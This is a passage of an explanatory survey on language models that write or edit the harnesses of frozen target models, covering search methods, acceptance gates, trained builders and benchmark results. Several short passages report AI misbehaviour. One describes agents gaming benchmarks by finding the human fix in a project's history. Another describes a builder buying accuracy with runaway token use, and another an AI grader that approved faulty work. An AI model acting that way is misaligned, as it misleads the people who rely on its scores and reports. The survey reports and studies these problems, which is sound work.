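# AI systems that build the harnesses of other AI systems: methods, measurement and human oversight

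## What is a harness, and why would one AI build it for another?

A harness is the software that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out tasks. A language model by itself can only take in and produce text, so the harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the commands in its replies (to open a file or run a program, for example), records earlier steps, keeps notes between sessions, checks results and ends the run. The coding products Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. People have written most harnesses by hand, but since early 2026 researchers have been giving more of the work to language models. One model, the builder, writes or edits the harness, and another, the target, does the tasks inside it. The target is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

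Researchers define "harness" differently. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the broadest definition, "Agent = Model + Harness", where an agent is a model that acts over many steps and the harness is everything else in the system. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) define it as the code that determines what the system stores, retrieves and shows to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it more narrowly still, as the loop that calls the model and passes on its requests, and treats the log of events and the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where commands run) as separate components. Most work on automatic harness building falls between these extremes and defines the harness as the software that supplies context, tools, memory, control flow and checks. The definition matters when an AI edits the harness, because the AI can change whatever the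 definition includes.

### One coding task, turn by turn

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four editable parts: context and state, control, the action interface, and verification and recovery. The two Google researchers started with a bare harness of 142 lines of Python, with one file for each part, and had a second model revise it. The run below is invented but follows the rules in the revised files.

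Suppose a user reports that a Python mathematics library returns the wrong sign when it simplifies an expression. The target has 12 turns to fix the bug, where a turn is one reply from the target and the harness's response to it. On turn 1, the context part builds a prompt containing the bug report, a list of the four available actions (run a shell command, view a file, edit a file, finish) and a status line with the number of turns used and edits made. The target replies with a command that searches the code for the simplification function. The control part parses the reply and counts the turn. The action part then runs the search in the sandbox. The search returns thousands of lines, so the action part shortens the output before sending it back to the target.

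On turns 2 and 3 the target views two files, and the action part returns a window of lines from each instead of the whole file. By turn 4 the search results are more than two turns old, so the context part replaces them with their opening and closing lines. Without this step, every old output would stay in the prompt and the model would reprocess it on every turn. The target then edits the line with the wrong sign.

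On turn 5 the target tries to finish, and the verification part checks whether at least one file has changed, whether the edited files compile, and whether a test run has succeeded since the last edit. The third check fails, so the harness blocks the exit and returns the reason as input for the next turn. The target runs the tests on turn 6, sees a failure, edits again on turn 7, gets a clean test run on turn 8 and finishes on turn 9. If it had not finished by turn 12, the control part would have ended the run. After the run, a program outside the sandbox grades the repair with tests that the target never saw. Other harnesses put more into control, such as a counter that triggers when the target repeats a failing command and a message that tells it to change course.

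The original 142-line harness had the same four files but none of the trimming, and its verification part accepted every request to finish. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target model for both harnesses, the original solved 2 of 40 test tasks, and most of its runs used up all 12 turns rereading large files. The revised harness solved 16 and used 46,700 tokens per task (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with 114,800 for the original. Forty tasks from two code projects make a small sample, and such a bare starting point leaves a lot of room for improvement.

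Shah and Kathrotia also tested whether written advice could do the same job. A model wrote a rule file for the target, and its first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. The target solved 1 task of 40, and its unverified exits on the project not used in development rose from 3 of 20 runs to 6. The target can fail to follow the instructions in its harness, but it cannot skip a check that runs in code.

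Code that the target writes for itself is a borderline case of a harness. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the model's own abilities, the infrastructure that the system supplies, and the programs that an agent creates while it works. If the target wrote a small test script on turn 6, the script would belong to the last group and would normally disappear with the sandbox. If the harness saved the script for later tasks, it would have the start of a skill bank, a stored set of reusable procedures that the target can load when needed.

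### The inner loop and the outer loop

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, write the whole system as a pair, $A = (f, H)$, where $f$ is the frozen model and $H$ the harness. The nine turns above are one pass through the inner loop, in which the target works on a single task $x$ and leaves behind an output $y$ and an execution trace $\tau$, the full record of what it saw, did and got back. The outer loop runs between batches of tasks. There the builder, $e$, reads the evidence $D_t$ that the runs up to round $t$ have produced and proposes a change to the harness:

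$$(\tau_x, y_x) = \text{Solve}\big((f, H_{t-1}),\, x\big)$$

$$H_t = \text{Apply}\big(H_{t-1},\; e(H_{t-1}, D_t)\big)$$

The model $f$ carries no time index because nothing in either loop alters it. The aim is the harness with the highest expected score on the kind of task in question:

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\text{score of } (f, H) \text{ on } x\,\big]$$

*EMHO* (2026) also applies this objective and these two loops to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, with a score of 1 for a completed episode and 0 for a failed one.

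No builder can compute that expectation, since it would need every possible task. Instead, it works from a validation set, the tasks it may use while revising the harness, and researchers keep a separate held-out test for the final score. Uplift is the target's score with the built harness minus its score without it, on the same tasks. The baseline varies between studies. Lin and colleagues subtract the score under the starting harness, which already contains some structure, while others subtract the score from a plain call to the model.

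In the outer loop of Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the builder revised one file at a time. It changed the context file first, and accuracy on the development and validation tasks rose fivefold. It then rewrote the action file and added a guard against finishing with no changes. For the control file, it proposed raising the turn limit from 12 to 18. Accuracy rose on the development tasks but fell on the validation tasks, and token use exceeded the cap of 110,000 per task. The edit therefore failed the acceptance gate, the test a change must pass before the system keeps it, which is why the illustrated run had 12 turns.

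### Who builds for whom

Three arrangements recur in this work, and they differ in what stands in the place of $e$.

The builder may be a separate, stronger model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a strong model a rule file, an example of how to call the weaker target, and 5% of the questions with their answers. The strong model could write any program around the target and test it any number of times. A person then ran the finished program on the full test. *Meta-Harness* also uses a builder separate from the target.

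Researchers can also train a model to build harnesses. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model with nine billion weights to patch the harness of a target model whose own weights stay frozen. The builder receives a batch of the target's failures and writes a patch that can act at four moments: when a task starts, before the target chooses an action, before the action reaches the environment, and after the result comes back. The target then reruns the same tasks with the patch in place, and the change in its average reward is the training signal used to update the builder's weights.

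In the remaining arrangement, $e$ and $f$ are the same model, so the harness is self-built. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run a model on a set of tasks, group its failures by cause, and have the same model, under its current harness, propose small edits. They keep an edit only if it raises the pass rate on at least one of two task sets and lowers it on neither. Some systems, including the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine, also let the model rewrite the code that makes the improvements.

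The right arrangement depends partly on the target. Shah and Kathrotia recommend an outside builder when the target is small or works in a field other than coding, because such a target cannot easily diagnose long traces and write runtime code. Zhang and colleagues note that outside help may be expensive or poorly matched to the target's particular failures. For a frontier model, there may be no stronger model to build the harness.

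### Why have a machine build it?

Harnesses go out of date as models change. An engineer at Anthropic has described a harness for long coding jobs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early when it judged that it was near the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The harness therefore cleared the window from time to time and started a fresh agent with a handoff note. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly did not stop early, so the engineer removed the resets. The engineer's general point is that each component of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and a new model can make that assumption false.

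Models from the same period also differ. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same minimal harness and let each revise its own copy. MiniMax M2.5's edits made it create required output files earlier and cut short unproductive tool use. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's edits made it check software dependencies in advance and stop repeating failed commands, and GLM-5's preserved environment settings from one shell command to the next. However, Lee and colleagues found a single mathematics harness that raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models that were not used in the search. Shah and Kathrotia, who reviewed a wider set of systems, conclude that checks in code carry over between models much better than the wording of prompts. Even an AI system that redid only the model-specific part after each release would save a good deal of work.

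Developing a harness by hand is slow. In the same Anthropic project, a second copy of Claude graded the first one's output, and in early runs it identified real faults but approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before the grading was reasonable. Simplifying the harness was no quicker. A drastic cut lost the performance and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer went back to removing one component at a time. In the meantime, Anthropic released another model, Opus 4.6. Automating this work also requires written criteria. Some of the faults were matters of taste in visual design, and the engineer had to turn that taste into written criteria before any loop could work on it.

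The remaining argument is cost. The newsletter bdtechtalks, in *A primer on self-improving agent harnesses*, says that training a model, or fine-tuning one (continuing its training on a narrower set of examples), is too expensive for most developers, and calls the harness the most accessible means of control. Qian and colleagues likewise present harness building as a way to improve a cheap model without retraining it. But the outer loop also has costs. Every candidate harness needs a fresh set of runs, and because those runs are expensive, a harness search gets far fewer steps than a search over single prompts, according to *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026). In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, the search took 100 runs of the target, and the tokens saved made up for those runs in fewer than 100 tasks of ordinary use. This compares the cost of search with running costs, so whether search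 is cheaper than training remains open.

Fine-tuning a model can improve it more than editing its harness does. Shao and colleagues raised their target model's average success rate on three benchmarks from 44.3% to 53.6% by editing its harness, and to 59.2% by fine-tuning it instead. Editing the harness of the fine-tuned model raised the rate to 64.2%. These results suggest that the two methods work better together, and that editing the harness is the natural choice when fine-tuning isn't possible.

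### From single tools to whole harnesses

The older systems built one piece of a harness and left the rest to people. In May 2023 Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had GPT-4 play the game Minecraft by writing small programs. A second GPT-4 agent judged whether each program worked. Those that passed went into a library, and the system later retrieved the most relevant ones. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts at four new tasks with it and in none of 12 without it. In the same month Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between two models. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three worked examples and tested it on three more, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 then applied the function to every later question of that type. Across six kinds of reasoning task the pair matched GPT-4 working in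 both roles, at much lower cost. In hindsight, *Voyager* was an early case of a model building for itself, and *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* was an early case of a strong model building for a weaker one. In 2024 the search widened from tools to the design of agents. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) had a "meta-agent" program new agents in code, drawing on its earlier discoveries, and AFlow searched over workflows, the graphs that set the order of model calls. By Shah and Kathrotia's account, this generation still treated the runtime inside each agent as fixed.

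Most work on searching over the whole harness dates from 2026. *Meta-Harness* appeared in March, and Lee and colleagues say their method became practical only when coding agents improved around the start of the year, because the builder has to navigate large folders of code and traces. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) followed in April with a system that raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. Practitioners took up the subject just as quickly. The software writer Fowler (2026) recalls in *Fragments* that nobody at a developers' retreat in Utah early in the year had heard of harness engineering, the craft of refining the code around a model. By July he was publishing notes from the next retreat, which had given it a whole session.

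## How does a model search for a better harness?

Shah and Kathrotia divide each round of the outer loop into diagnosis, proposal, validation and deployment. The system runs the current harness on development tasks and looks for recurring failures. The builder proposes a code change based on the diagnosis. The system tests the changed harness on validation tasks and rejects edits that break something, waste tokens or help only on the tasks that prompted them. Finally, it merges the accepted edit into the harness, stores it in an archive that later rounds can branch from, or sets up a router that picks a version of the harness for each new task.

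A failed run is hard to diagnose because the cause can be the harness, the model or bad luck. Shah and Kathrotia suggest comparing the target's reasoning with what happened when it acted. The harness is at fault if, for example, the reasoning identified the right fix, or one of several retries solved the task, but the run still failed because the edit tool rejected the patch format or the shell lost its working directory. If the tools worked, the context was intact and every retry got the substance wrong, the builder should leave the harness alone and use its test runs for something else. One trace isn't enough to tell, because a builder that adds a rule after a single failure may be guarding against a mistake that would never have happened again.

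### Meta-Harness, step by step

Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues' system, leaves nearly all of this work to the builder, a coding agent (Claude Code running Opus 4.6) that uses a folder of files as its memory. Before the search starts, a scoring program runs a few existing harnesses on the search set, the tasks that the builder may learn from. The program saves the source code, scores and execution traces of each harness in a separate directory.

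In each iteration the builder searches the folder with ordinary terminal commands and chooses which files to open. It has to be selective, because scoring one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than the builder's context window holds. It then writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file, either by patching an old one or by starting from scratch. A test that takes seconds rejects any file that fails to load or to handle a few examples. The scoring program, which the builder does not run, evaluates the remaining harnesses on the whole search set and adds their code, scores and traces to the folder. A typical search runs for 20 iterations, tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

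The builder doesn't have to continue from the latest or best harness, and the folder keeps every candidate. The system also tracks a frontier of accuracy against context use. A harness stays on the frontier unless another matches its accuracy with less context or beats its accuracy with the same amount.

A search on text classification ended with eight harnesses on the frontier, which trades accuracy against added context. The harness that adds the least context, about 5,400 characters, scored 40.1%. It makes two short calls to the target. In the first, the target gets the five most similar labelled examples and drafts a label. In the second, it gets five examples with that label and five with other labels, and keeps or changes its draft. The most accurate harness scored 48.6% and added about 45,500 characters. It builds a single long prompt that lists every valid label, gives a relevant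 example of each, and puts very similar examples with different labels side by side. Lee and colleagues used this harness in their main comparisons, but a developer with a small budget could pick one that adds less context.

People still steer the search by writing a short instruction file that lists where the builder can find things, which files it must not touch and what it should optimise. In Lee and colleagues' experience, rewriting this file improved the search more than adding iterations or candidates did, and they advise doing a few short trial runs just to debug it. So some of the manual work moves from writing the harness to writing the instructions for building it.

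### Why raw traces help

Earlier systems that used a language model to improve prompts or code gave it much less to read. Lee and colleagues estimate that six of them supplied between 2,000 and 26,000 tokens per evaluation, mostly scores, short critiques or summaries. That can be enough to improve a single prompt. But in a harness, a decision about what to store at step 3 can cause a failure at step 30, and the score shows only that the run failed.

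Lee and colleagues tested how much the record of earlier candidates matters by running the text-classification search with three versions of it. With code and scores only, the median candidate reached 34.6% on the search tasks and the best reached 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model did not help, with a median of 34.9% and a best of 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0% and the best was 56.7%. The gap is large, but the test covers one kind of task and one way of writing summaries.

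The log of a search on terminal tasks shows how a builder uses traces. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The builder's first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a new prompt that told the target to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Before the third attempt, the builder compared them, noticed that both used the new prompt, and concluded that the target was deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept two of the fixes and got 63.3%. Three further changes, to the completion logic, the prompt and the waiting time between commands, also lowered the score. The builder then wrote that all six candidates had altered parts that already worked, and that it would only add something this time. The seventh harness scored highest in the search. It runs one command before the first turn and gives the target a list of the files, programming languages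 and package managers in its sandbox.

A table of scores would have shown only six losses in a row. The builder's explanation for those losses is still a hypothesis, because the builder isolated the prompt only once and the result of that test was slightly below the starting score.

### What Meta-Harness achieved

The text-classification target, GPT-OSS-120B, had to match case descriptions to criminal charges, symptoms to diseases, and molecules to the chemicals used to make them. On test examples, the chosen harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for Agentic Context Engineering, the best hand-designed method, and used less than a quarter as much extra context. It scored higher than Agentic Context Engineering on criminal charges (45% against 29%) and diseases (86.8% against 77.8%), but lower on chemistry (14% against 16%). On nine datasets that played no part in the search, it averaged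 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for Agentic Context Engineering.

Lee and colleagues also gave other automatic methods the same builder model and number of evaluations as Meta-Harness. The best of them, TTT-Discover, reached 45.6% on the search tasks, compared with 56.7% for Meta-Harness. Sampling independent variations of the starting harness, with no search strategy, reached 44.2%. This suggests that a sophisticated search strategy adds little when feedback is limited.

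For mathematics, the builder wrote a harness that searches a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems and shows some to the target as examples. It sorts each problem by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else, and picks examples differently for each category. The search used 250 problems and produced 109 candidate harnesses. The chosen harness produced the average gain of 4.7 points on new olympiad-level problems. Lee and colleagues call all five of the models they tested held-out, but they selected the harness by its scores with one of them, GPT-OSS-20B. Excluding that model makes little difference, since the average gain on the other four is about 5.1 points. The choice of baseline matters more, because ordinary keyword search over the same collection already gained 3.4 points, which leaves about 1.3 points for what the builder invented.

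On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the discovered harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness the search started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, while the best hand-built entry scored 35.5%. ForgeCode, another hand-built harness, had a higher score on the Opus leaderboard, 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from ForgeCode's public code.

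They used the same 89 tasks to search for harnesses and to score them. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split and that others tune on it too, and they checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks. But the scores show how well the search can fit a known benchmark, and are weak evidence of performance on new tasks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) reran the method for *Elicitation or Expansion?* and found that on static tasks such as text classification, it mostly made the target succeed more often on problems it could already solve some of the time.

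### Trees, settings and modules

Meta-Harness lets the builder decide which earlier harness to develop further. *HarnessFlow*, by Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), makes that decision with a formula and leaves the builder to write the code. It arranges all candidates in a tree, where each harness is the child of the one it modifies. For each new attempt it takes the five best harnesses so far and draws one at random, with probability

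$$P(i) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the validation score of harness $i$ and $d_i$ is the number of children it has. The left-hand term favours high scores, and the right-hand term favours harnesses that the builder has not yet tried to improve. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.35, balances the two. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a difference in score counts, and Hong and colleagues tie it to the noise in the scores.

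Suppose the choice is between two harnesses. One scores 0.70 and has three children, and the other scores 0.65 and has none. With $\tau = 0.05$, score alone would give the higher-scoring harness a 73% chance of selection. The full formula lowers that to 55%, so the one with no children gets nearly half of the attempts.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks in coding, web use and office-style tasks, with 15 candidates per benchmark and separate test tasks. The target was GPT-5.4-mini. The finished harnesses averaged 69.48%, compared with 58.59% for the starting harnesses and 65.53% for Meta-Harness with the same builder and number of candidates. On three of the benchmarks, they also tried each half of the formula alone. Choosing parents only by score averaged 73.93%, choosing only by neglect 73.65%, and using the full formula 79.33%. Meta-Harness averaged 73.4% on the same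 three, so combining the halves seems to account for most of the advantage there. The published error margins come from running each finished harness five times, so they don't show how much results would differ between searches. That difference could be large because the method picks parents at random.

A much narrower search changes no code. In *HARBOR*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) of JPMorgan Chase started from a Python version of the Codex harness with nine optional features, such as a cache for tool results, a memory shared between tasks, and compression of old turns. With every feature off, GPT-5.4-nano passed 15 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Tuning by hand raised this to 17 with five features on, but the score fell to 13 after they added a step in which the model reviewed its own answer, and to 12 when they replaced that step with three techniques from published papers.

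Sengupta and Wang then automated the choice with Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning systems that are expensive to test. A statistical model predicts the pass rate of each combination of settings and how uncertain that prediction is. The search tests the combinations expected to give the most information per dollar, starting with as few as eight tasks. It chose two features and passed 17 tasks, which equals the best manual result. But Sengupta and Wang estimate the noise at about three passes either way. The five combinations they ran on the full suite passed between 14 and 19 tasks, and they attribute the 19 to luck. None of these results is clearly better than leaving every feature off.

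The search was more useful for finding faults. Usage counters showed that one feature stored notes that no later task could retrieve, and that another was never connected to the program that ran the agent. Both had seemed merely unhelpful. The memory feature in the winning pair had the same fault, so in practice that harness had one working feature. Sengupta and Wang also note that 81 of the 89 tasks passed under at least one configuration, which they read as room for better tuning. Part of that total must come from repeated attempts, since a target that tries a task many times will sometimes pass by chance. A search over settings can also only combine features that people have already written.

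*ModularRSI*, by Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), lets the builder write code but confines each search to one part of the harness. Five copies of the starting harness evolve separately, one for each module: the main loop, tool use, the handling of tool output, context management, and the decision that a task is complete. The builder, which is the same model as the target, compares successful and failed runs of the same task. It counts how many different tasks support each proposed change and works on the ten changes with the most support. A final round combines the five modules and resolves conflicts between them, such as an output filter that trims the error message a new check needs to read.

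Wu and colleagues evolved the harness on 120 tasks built separately from the benchmarks. The evolved harness scored 52.43% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 47.57% for the starting harness and 49.44% for Meta-Harness on a matched budget. These scores correspond to 140, 127 and 132 successes in 267 attempts (three runs of 89 tasks), so the lead over Meta-Harness is small, at eight successes.

### A token budget and an acceptance gate

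A builder that is rewarded only for accuracy can buy it with longer runs and more text. Shah and Kathrotia therefore write the aim of the search with two constraints:

$$\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[C(h)] \le B_{\text{tok}}, \quad G_{\text{val}}(h, h_0) = 1$$

$R(h)$ is 1 when the target solves a task with harness $h$ and 0 when it fails, $C(h)$ is the number of tokens the target uses, and $B_{\text{tok}}$ is the most it may use on average. The acceptance gate $G_{\text{val}}$ equals 1 only if the changed lines of code run and the harness does no worse than the starting harness $h_0$ on validation tasks.

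Other systems set their gates differently. ModularRSI checks that the edited program is valid, has the builder reread its own changes for tricks that fit only particular tasks, and runs two random tasks to see whether anything crashes. These checks catch broken code, but they don't measure whether the harness has improved. HARBOR rejects a configuration if a pessimistic estimate of its pass rate is too far below the score with every feature off.

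*SoL-Pi* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched for changes that make a harness more efficient. It accepted a change only if every measure of ability stayed within a tolerance fixed in advance and at least one measure of efficiency improved. The search kept four mechanisms out of 152 proposed directions. On a benchmark of 51 long tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, the four together cut token traffic by 49.0% and cost by a third. The average score also fell from 44.8 to 42.0, which shows that a tolerance can allow some loss of ability.

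Gates also have drawbacks for the search. In Meta-Harness's terminal run, the builder found the best candidate by studying six earlier ones that had scored below the starting point. A system that deletes every rejected edit would lose that evidence. Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow both keep a record of failed candidates for the builder to read. Luck alone can also change the score by three passes in 89, so a rule that an edit must not lower the validation score will block some good edits and admit some useless ones, especially when the validation set is small.

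### Gated and ungated edits compared

Shah and Kathrotia's own experiment compares a gated search with an ungated one. They took 60 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects. Forty came from the mathematics library SymPy, which they split into 12 for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. The other 20, from the web framework Django, were used only for testing. Gemini 4 Carbon was the builder, with Gemini 4 Argon as a fallback when Carbon timed out, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the target. All the builders read the same development traces. The researchers then moved the finished harnesses, unchanged, to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon.

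| Harness | Solved, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved, Gemini 4 Argon | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 114,800 | 4 of 40 (10.0%) | 140,400 |
| Starting harness, best of three tries | 2 of 40 (5.0%) | 237,600 | – | – |
| Written rules only | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 60,500 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 143,900 |
| Ungated rewrite of all four files | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 451,600 | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 284,700 |
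| Gated edits, one file at a time | 16 of 40 (40.0%) | 46,700 | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 64,800 |

Retrying did not help, because the context filled up in the same way each time. The ungated rewrite helped a lot, but mainly by raising the target's limit from 12 turns to 28 and keeping recent file contents and command output at full length, so the prompt grew with every turn. One run used more than 2.8 million tokens. Without that run, the average would still be about 390,000, more than eight times the gated harness's average.

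The gated search accepted the context, action and verification edits. It rejected the control edit, which raised the turn limit, because validation accuracy fell and token use exceeded the cap. The ungated rewrite had made a much larger change of the same kind.

Forty tasks are enough to show that both new harnesses clearly beat the starting one, but not to rank the two. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 55% for 16 successes out of 40, and about 1% to 17% for 2 out of 40. The new harnesses differ by only one task, 17 against 16, and their order reverses with Gemini 4 Argon. The gate used only eight validation tasks, so one task moves the score by 12.5 points. The control edit's breach of the token cap was therefore a firmer reason to refuse it than its fall in accuracy.

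The two searches differed in more than the gate. The gated search used 100 runs of the target under a token cap, while the rewrite used 24 runs and had no cap. A rewrite of all four files under the same cap might also have kept token use low, but the experiment didn't test this. The success of the rewrite seems to conflict with the ModularRSI result, since Shah and Kathrotia report that editing every module at once left a harness worse than the one it started from. The rewrite probably succeeded because its starting harness was bare, whereas a mature harness has more working parts to break.

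### What builders keep inventing

Across the systems that Shah and Kathrotia reviewed, builders working on different tasks arrived at many of the same mechanisms:

- Checks before stopping make the target show that the required files exist, the tests pass and the patch contains no stray edits before it can finish. On coding and terminal tasks these bring some of the largest gains, because agents so often quit early.
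- Loop breakers redirect a target that keeps repeating a command or an error.
- Recovery from empty turns handles a model that spends its whole reasoning allowance without acting. The harness summarises where the reasoning stalled and prompts the model to continue.
- Persistent state carries the working directory and other settings from one command to the next, and keeps notes on the current task apart from lessons for later ones.
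- Checks on the screen or the physical scene confirm that a click or a robot's movement had its intended effect before the next step.

Builders also reduce how much the target has to read. In Liu and colleagues' system, the harness sends a large tool result in full for two requests, then replaces it with a short excerpt and a reference that the target can use to retrieve the rest. It also combines an edit and the test that follows it into one request. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked bug reports, HarnessFlow's builder added a search through the project's history, better handling of Python versions, a search by function name and a way to shorten large patches. Together these raised the validation score from 67.6% to 79.2%. The history search is somewhat suspect, because agents on similar benchmarks have found the human fix in a project's history. Shah and Kathrotia removed the history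 from their sandboxes for that reason.

Verification is the most common mechanism, but it can do harm. The builder in Meta-Harness's terminal run found traces in which the target had solved a task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps verifying it, because each verification command reset the completion check. In Sengupta and Wang's manual tuning, asking GPT-5.4-nano to review its own answer mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones, although a similar step had helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet. The reliability of self-review depends on the model, whereas running the tests gives the same result whichever model is inside the harness.

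## Can a model be trained to build harnesses?

Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow use test scores to choose which harness to keep, but not to train the model that builds them. The builder's weights stay the same throughout the search, and anything it works out is kept only in that search's files. Harness-R1, by Shao and colleagues, uses the scores to train the builder, which then writes a patch in one go, without searching.

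### How Harness-R1 trains its builder

The builder and the target both start as copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The tasks come from three simulated environments. In WebShop an agent finds and buys a product that matches a request, in ALFWorld it does household chores by typing commands, and in DBBench it answers questions about a database or edits its records.

The target first attempts a batch of tasks with its ordinary harness. A fixed program discards the successes and condenses the failures into a "failure packet", which lists what each task required, some of the target's actions with the environment's replies, and how the attempt ended. The builder reads the packet once, reasons about what keeps going wrong, and writes short Python functions that attach to the harness at up to four points in a run. At the start of a task or before a decision, a function can only add text for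 the target to read. Just before an action, it can block the action and ask the target to choose again or, in some environments, replace the action. After the environment replies, it can suggest a way to recover from a mistake.

The builder's instructions forbid it from hard-coding answers to particular tasks, such as product codes or database values. In one WebShop batch, the target kept pressing "Buy Now" before choosing a required option. The builder wrote a function that blocks a purchase if the price is over budget or a required option is still open. When asked for a black-brown hairpiece under $40, the target again tried to buy without picking a colour. The function blocked the purchase, and the target picked the colour and bought the item. Full successes in the batch rose from 2 to 5 out of 10.

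The builder's reward is the target's average gain when it reruns the batch, including the tasks it solved the first time:

$$r(B,P)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i^{P}-R_i^{0}\right) & \text{if the patch is valid and the rerun finishes}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$B$ is the batch of $n$ tasks, $P$ is the patch, and $R_i^0$ and $R_i^P$ are the target's rewards on task $i$ before and after patching. A patch that fails validation or changes nothing gets zero reward, while a working patch that makes the target worse gets a negative reward. Solved tasks count too, so a patch that repairs two failures and breaks two successes gets zero reward.

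An untrained 9B model would probably get zero reward most of the time and so have little to learn from. Shao and colleagues therefore began with supervised training, in which the builder learns to imitate examples. A much stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote patches for failure packets, and the researchers kept a patch only if it ran, the rerun finished and the average reward did not fall. This left 877 examples from tasks that the next stage did not use.

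The next stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward steers the changes to the weights. The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. The builder writes eight patches for each packet, and the target reruns the whole batch with each one. Every patch then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the other seven:

$$\hat{A}_k=\frac{r_k-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

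Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Suppose the batch has ten tasks, each scored 0 or 1, and the eight patches get rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. One of the zeros might be a patch that failed to load, and another a patch that fixed one task and broke one. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +2, +1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two patches more likely and the last three less likely. It doesn't push the three patches that fixed one task each, because their reward equals the mean. Without this normalization, a mediocre patch for an easy packet could receive more than a good patch for a hard one. If all eight patches scored the same, the builder would learn nothing from the packet.

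The method needs many runs of the target. With ten tasks per batch, scoring the patches for one packet takes 80 runs, and Shao and colleagues trained on roughly 1,500 packets.

### Trained builders and prompted ones

Most of the rise from 44.3% to 53.6% came from reinforcement learning, since the builder with only supervised training reached 46.4%. Scores rose the most on ALFWorld, from 40.6% to 53.2%. They rose from 31.2% to 42.2% on WebShop and from 61.0% to 65.3% on DBBench.

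Shao and colleagues also tested six much larger models as builders, prompting them but not training them for the job. The best, GLM-5.2, raised the target's average to 48.8%. GPT-5.5 raised it to 47.9%, less than the small builder that had learned from its examples did, and Gemini 3.5 Flash left it unchanged from its starting value. With no builder, the target reached 47.5% using a standard prompt that has it write out its reasoning before each action.

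Of Gemini's 39 valid patches for ALFWorld, 21 lowered the success rate of their batch and 12 raised it. The worst patch took a batch from 7 successes to none. It guessed which stage a task had reached and forced the matching action. On tasks with two objects, which the target had been handling correctly, this made the target put down the first object before collecting the second.

But the larger models had to write each patch without seeing it run. A builder in a search such as Meta-Harness tests its candidates and reads the traces, so it could have noticed that a patch cut a batch's successes from seven to none. The comparison shows that training helps a model write a good patch on the first try, but not that a small trained builder beats a strong one that is allowed to search.

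To find out which parts of the patches mattered, Shao and colleagues switched off one of the four points at a time. The score was 53.1% with the complete patches and 44.2% with none. Switching off the functions that run before an action lowered the score by 3.9 points, and switching off those that respond to feedback lowered it by 3.3. Removing the guidance at the start lowered it by 0.9 points, and removing the messages before decisions lowered it by 0.6. This fits Shah and Kathrotia's finding that checks in code do more than written advice. The results also varied by environment. The WebShop patches acted only before actions, so the gain disappeared without those functions. In ALFWorld, nearly all of the gain came from the functions that run after feedback, probably because they also record which stage the task has reached, and the other functions use that record.

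Improving a fine-tuned target from 59.2% to 64.2% with a harness required training a new builder for that target. Most of the gain came from ALFWorld, where the score rose from 71.2% to 84.0%. DBBench gained 2.0 points and WebShop 0.4. The evidence that harness building adds to the gains from fine-tuning therefore comes largely from one environment.

### A reward from the tasks already seen

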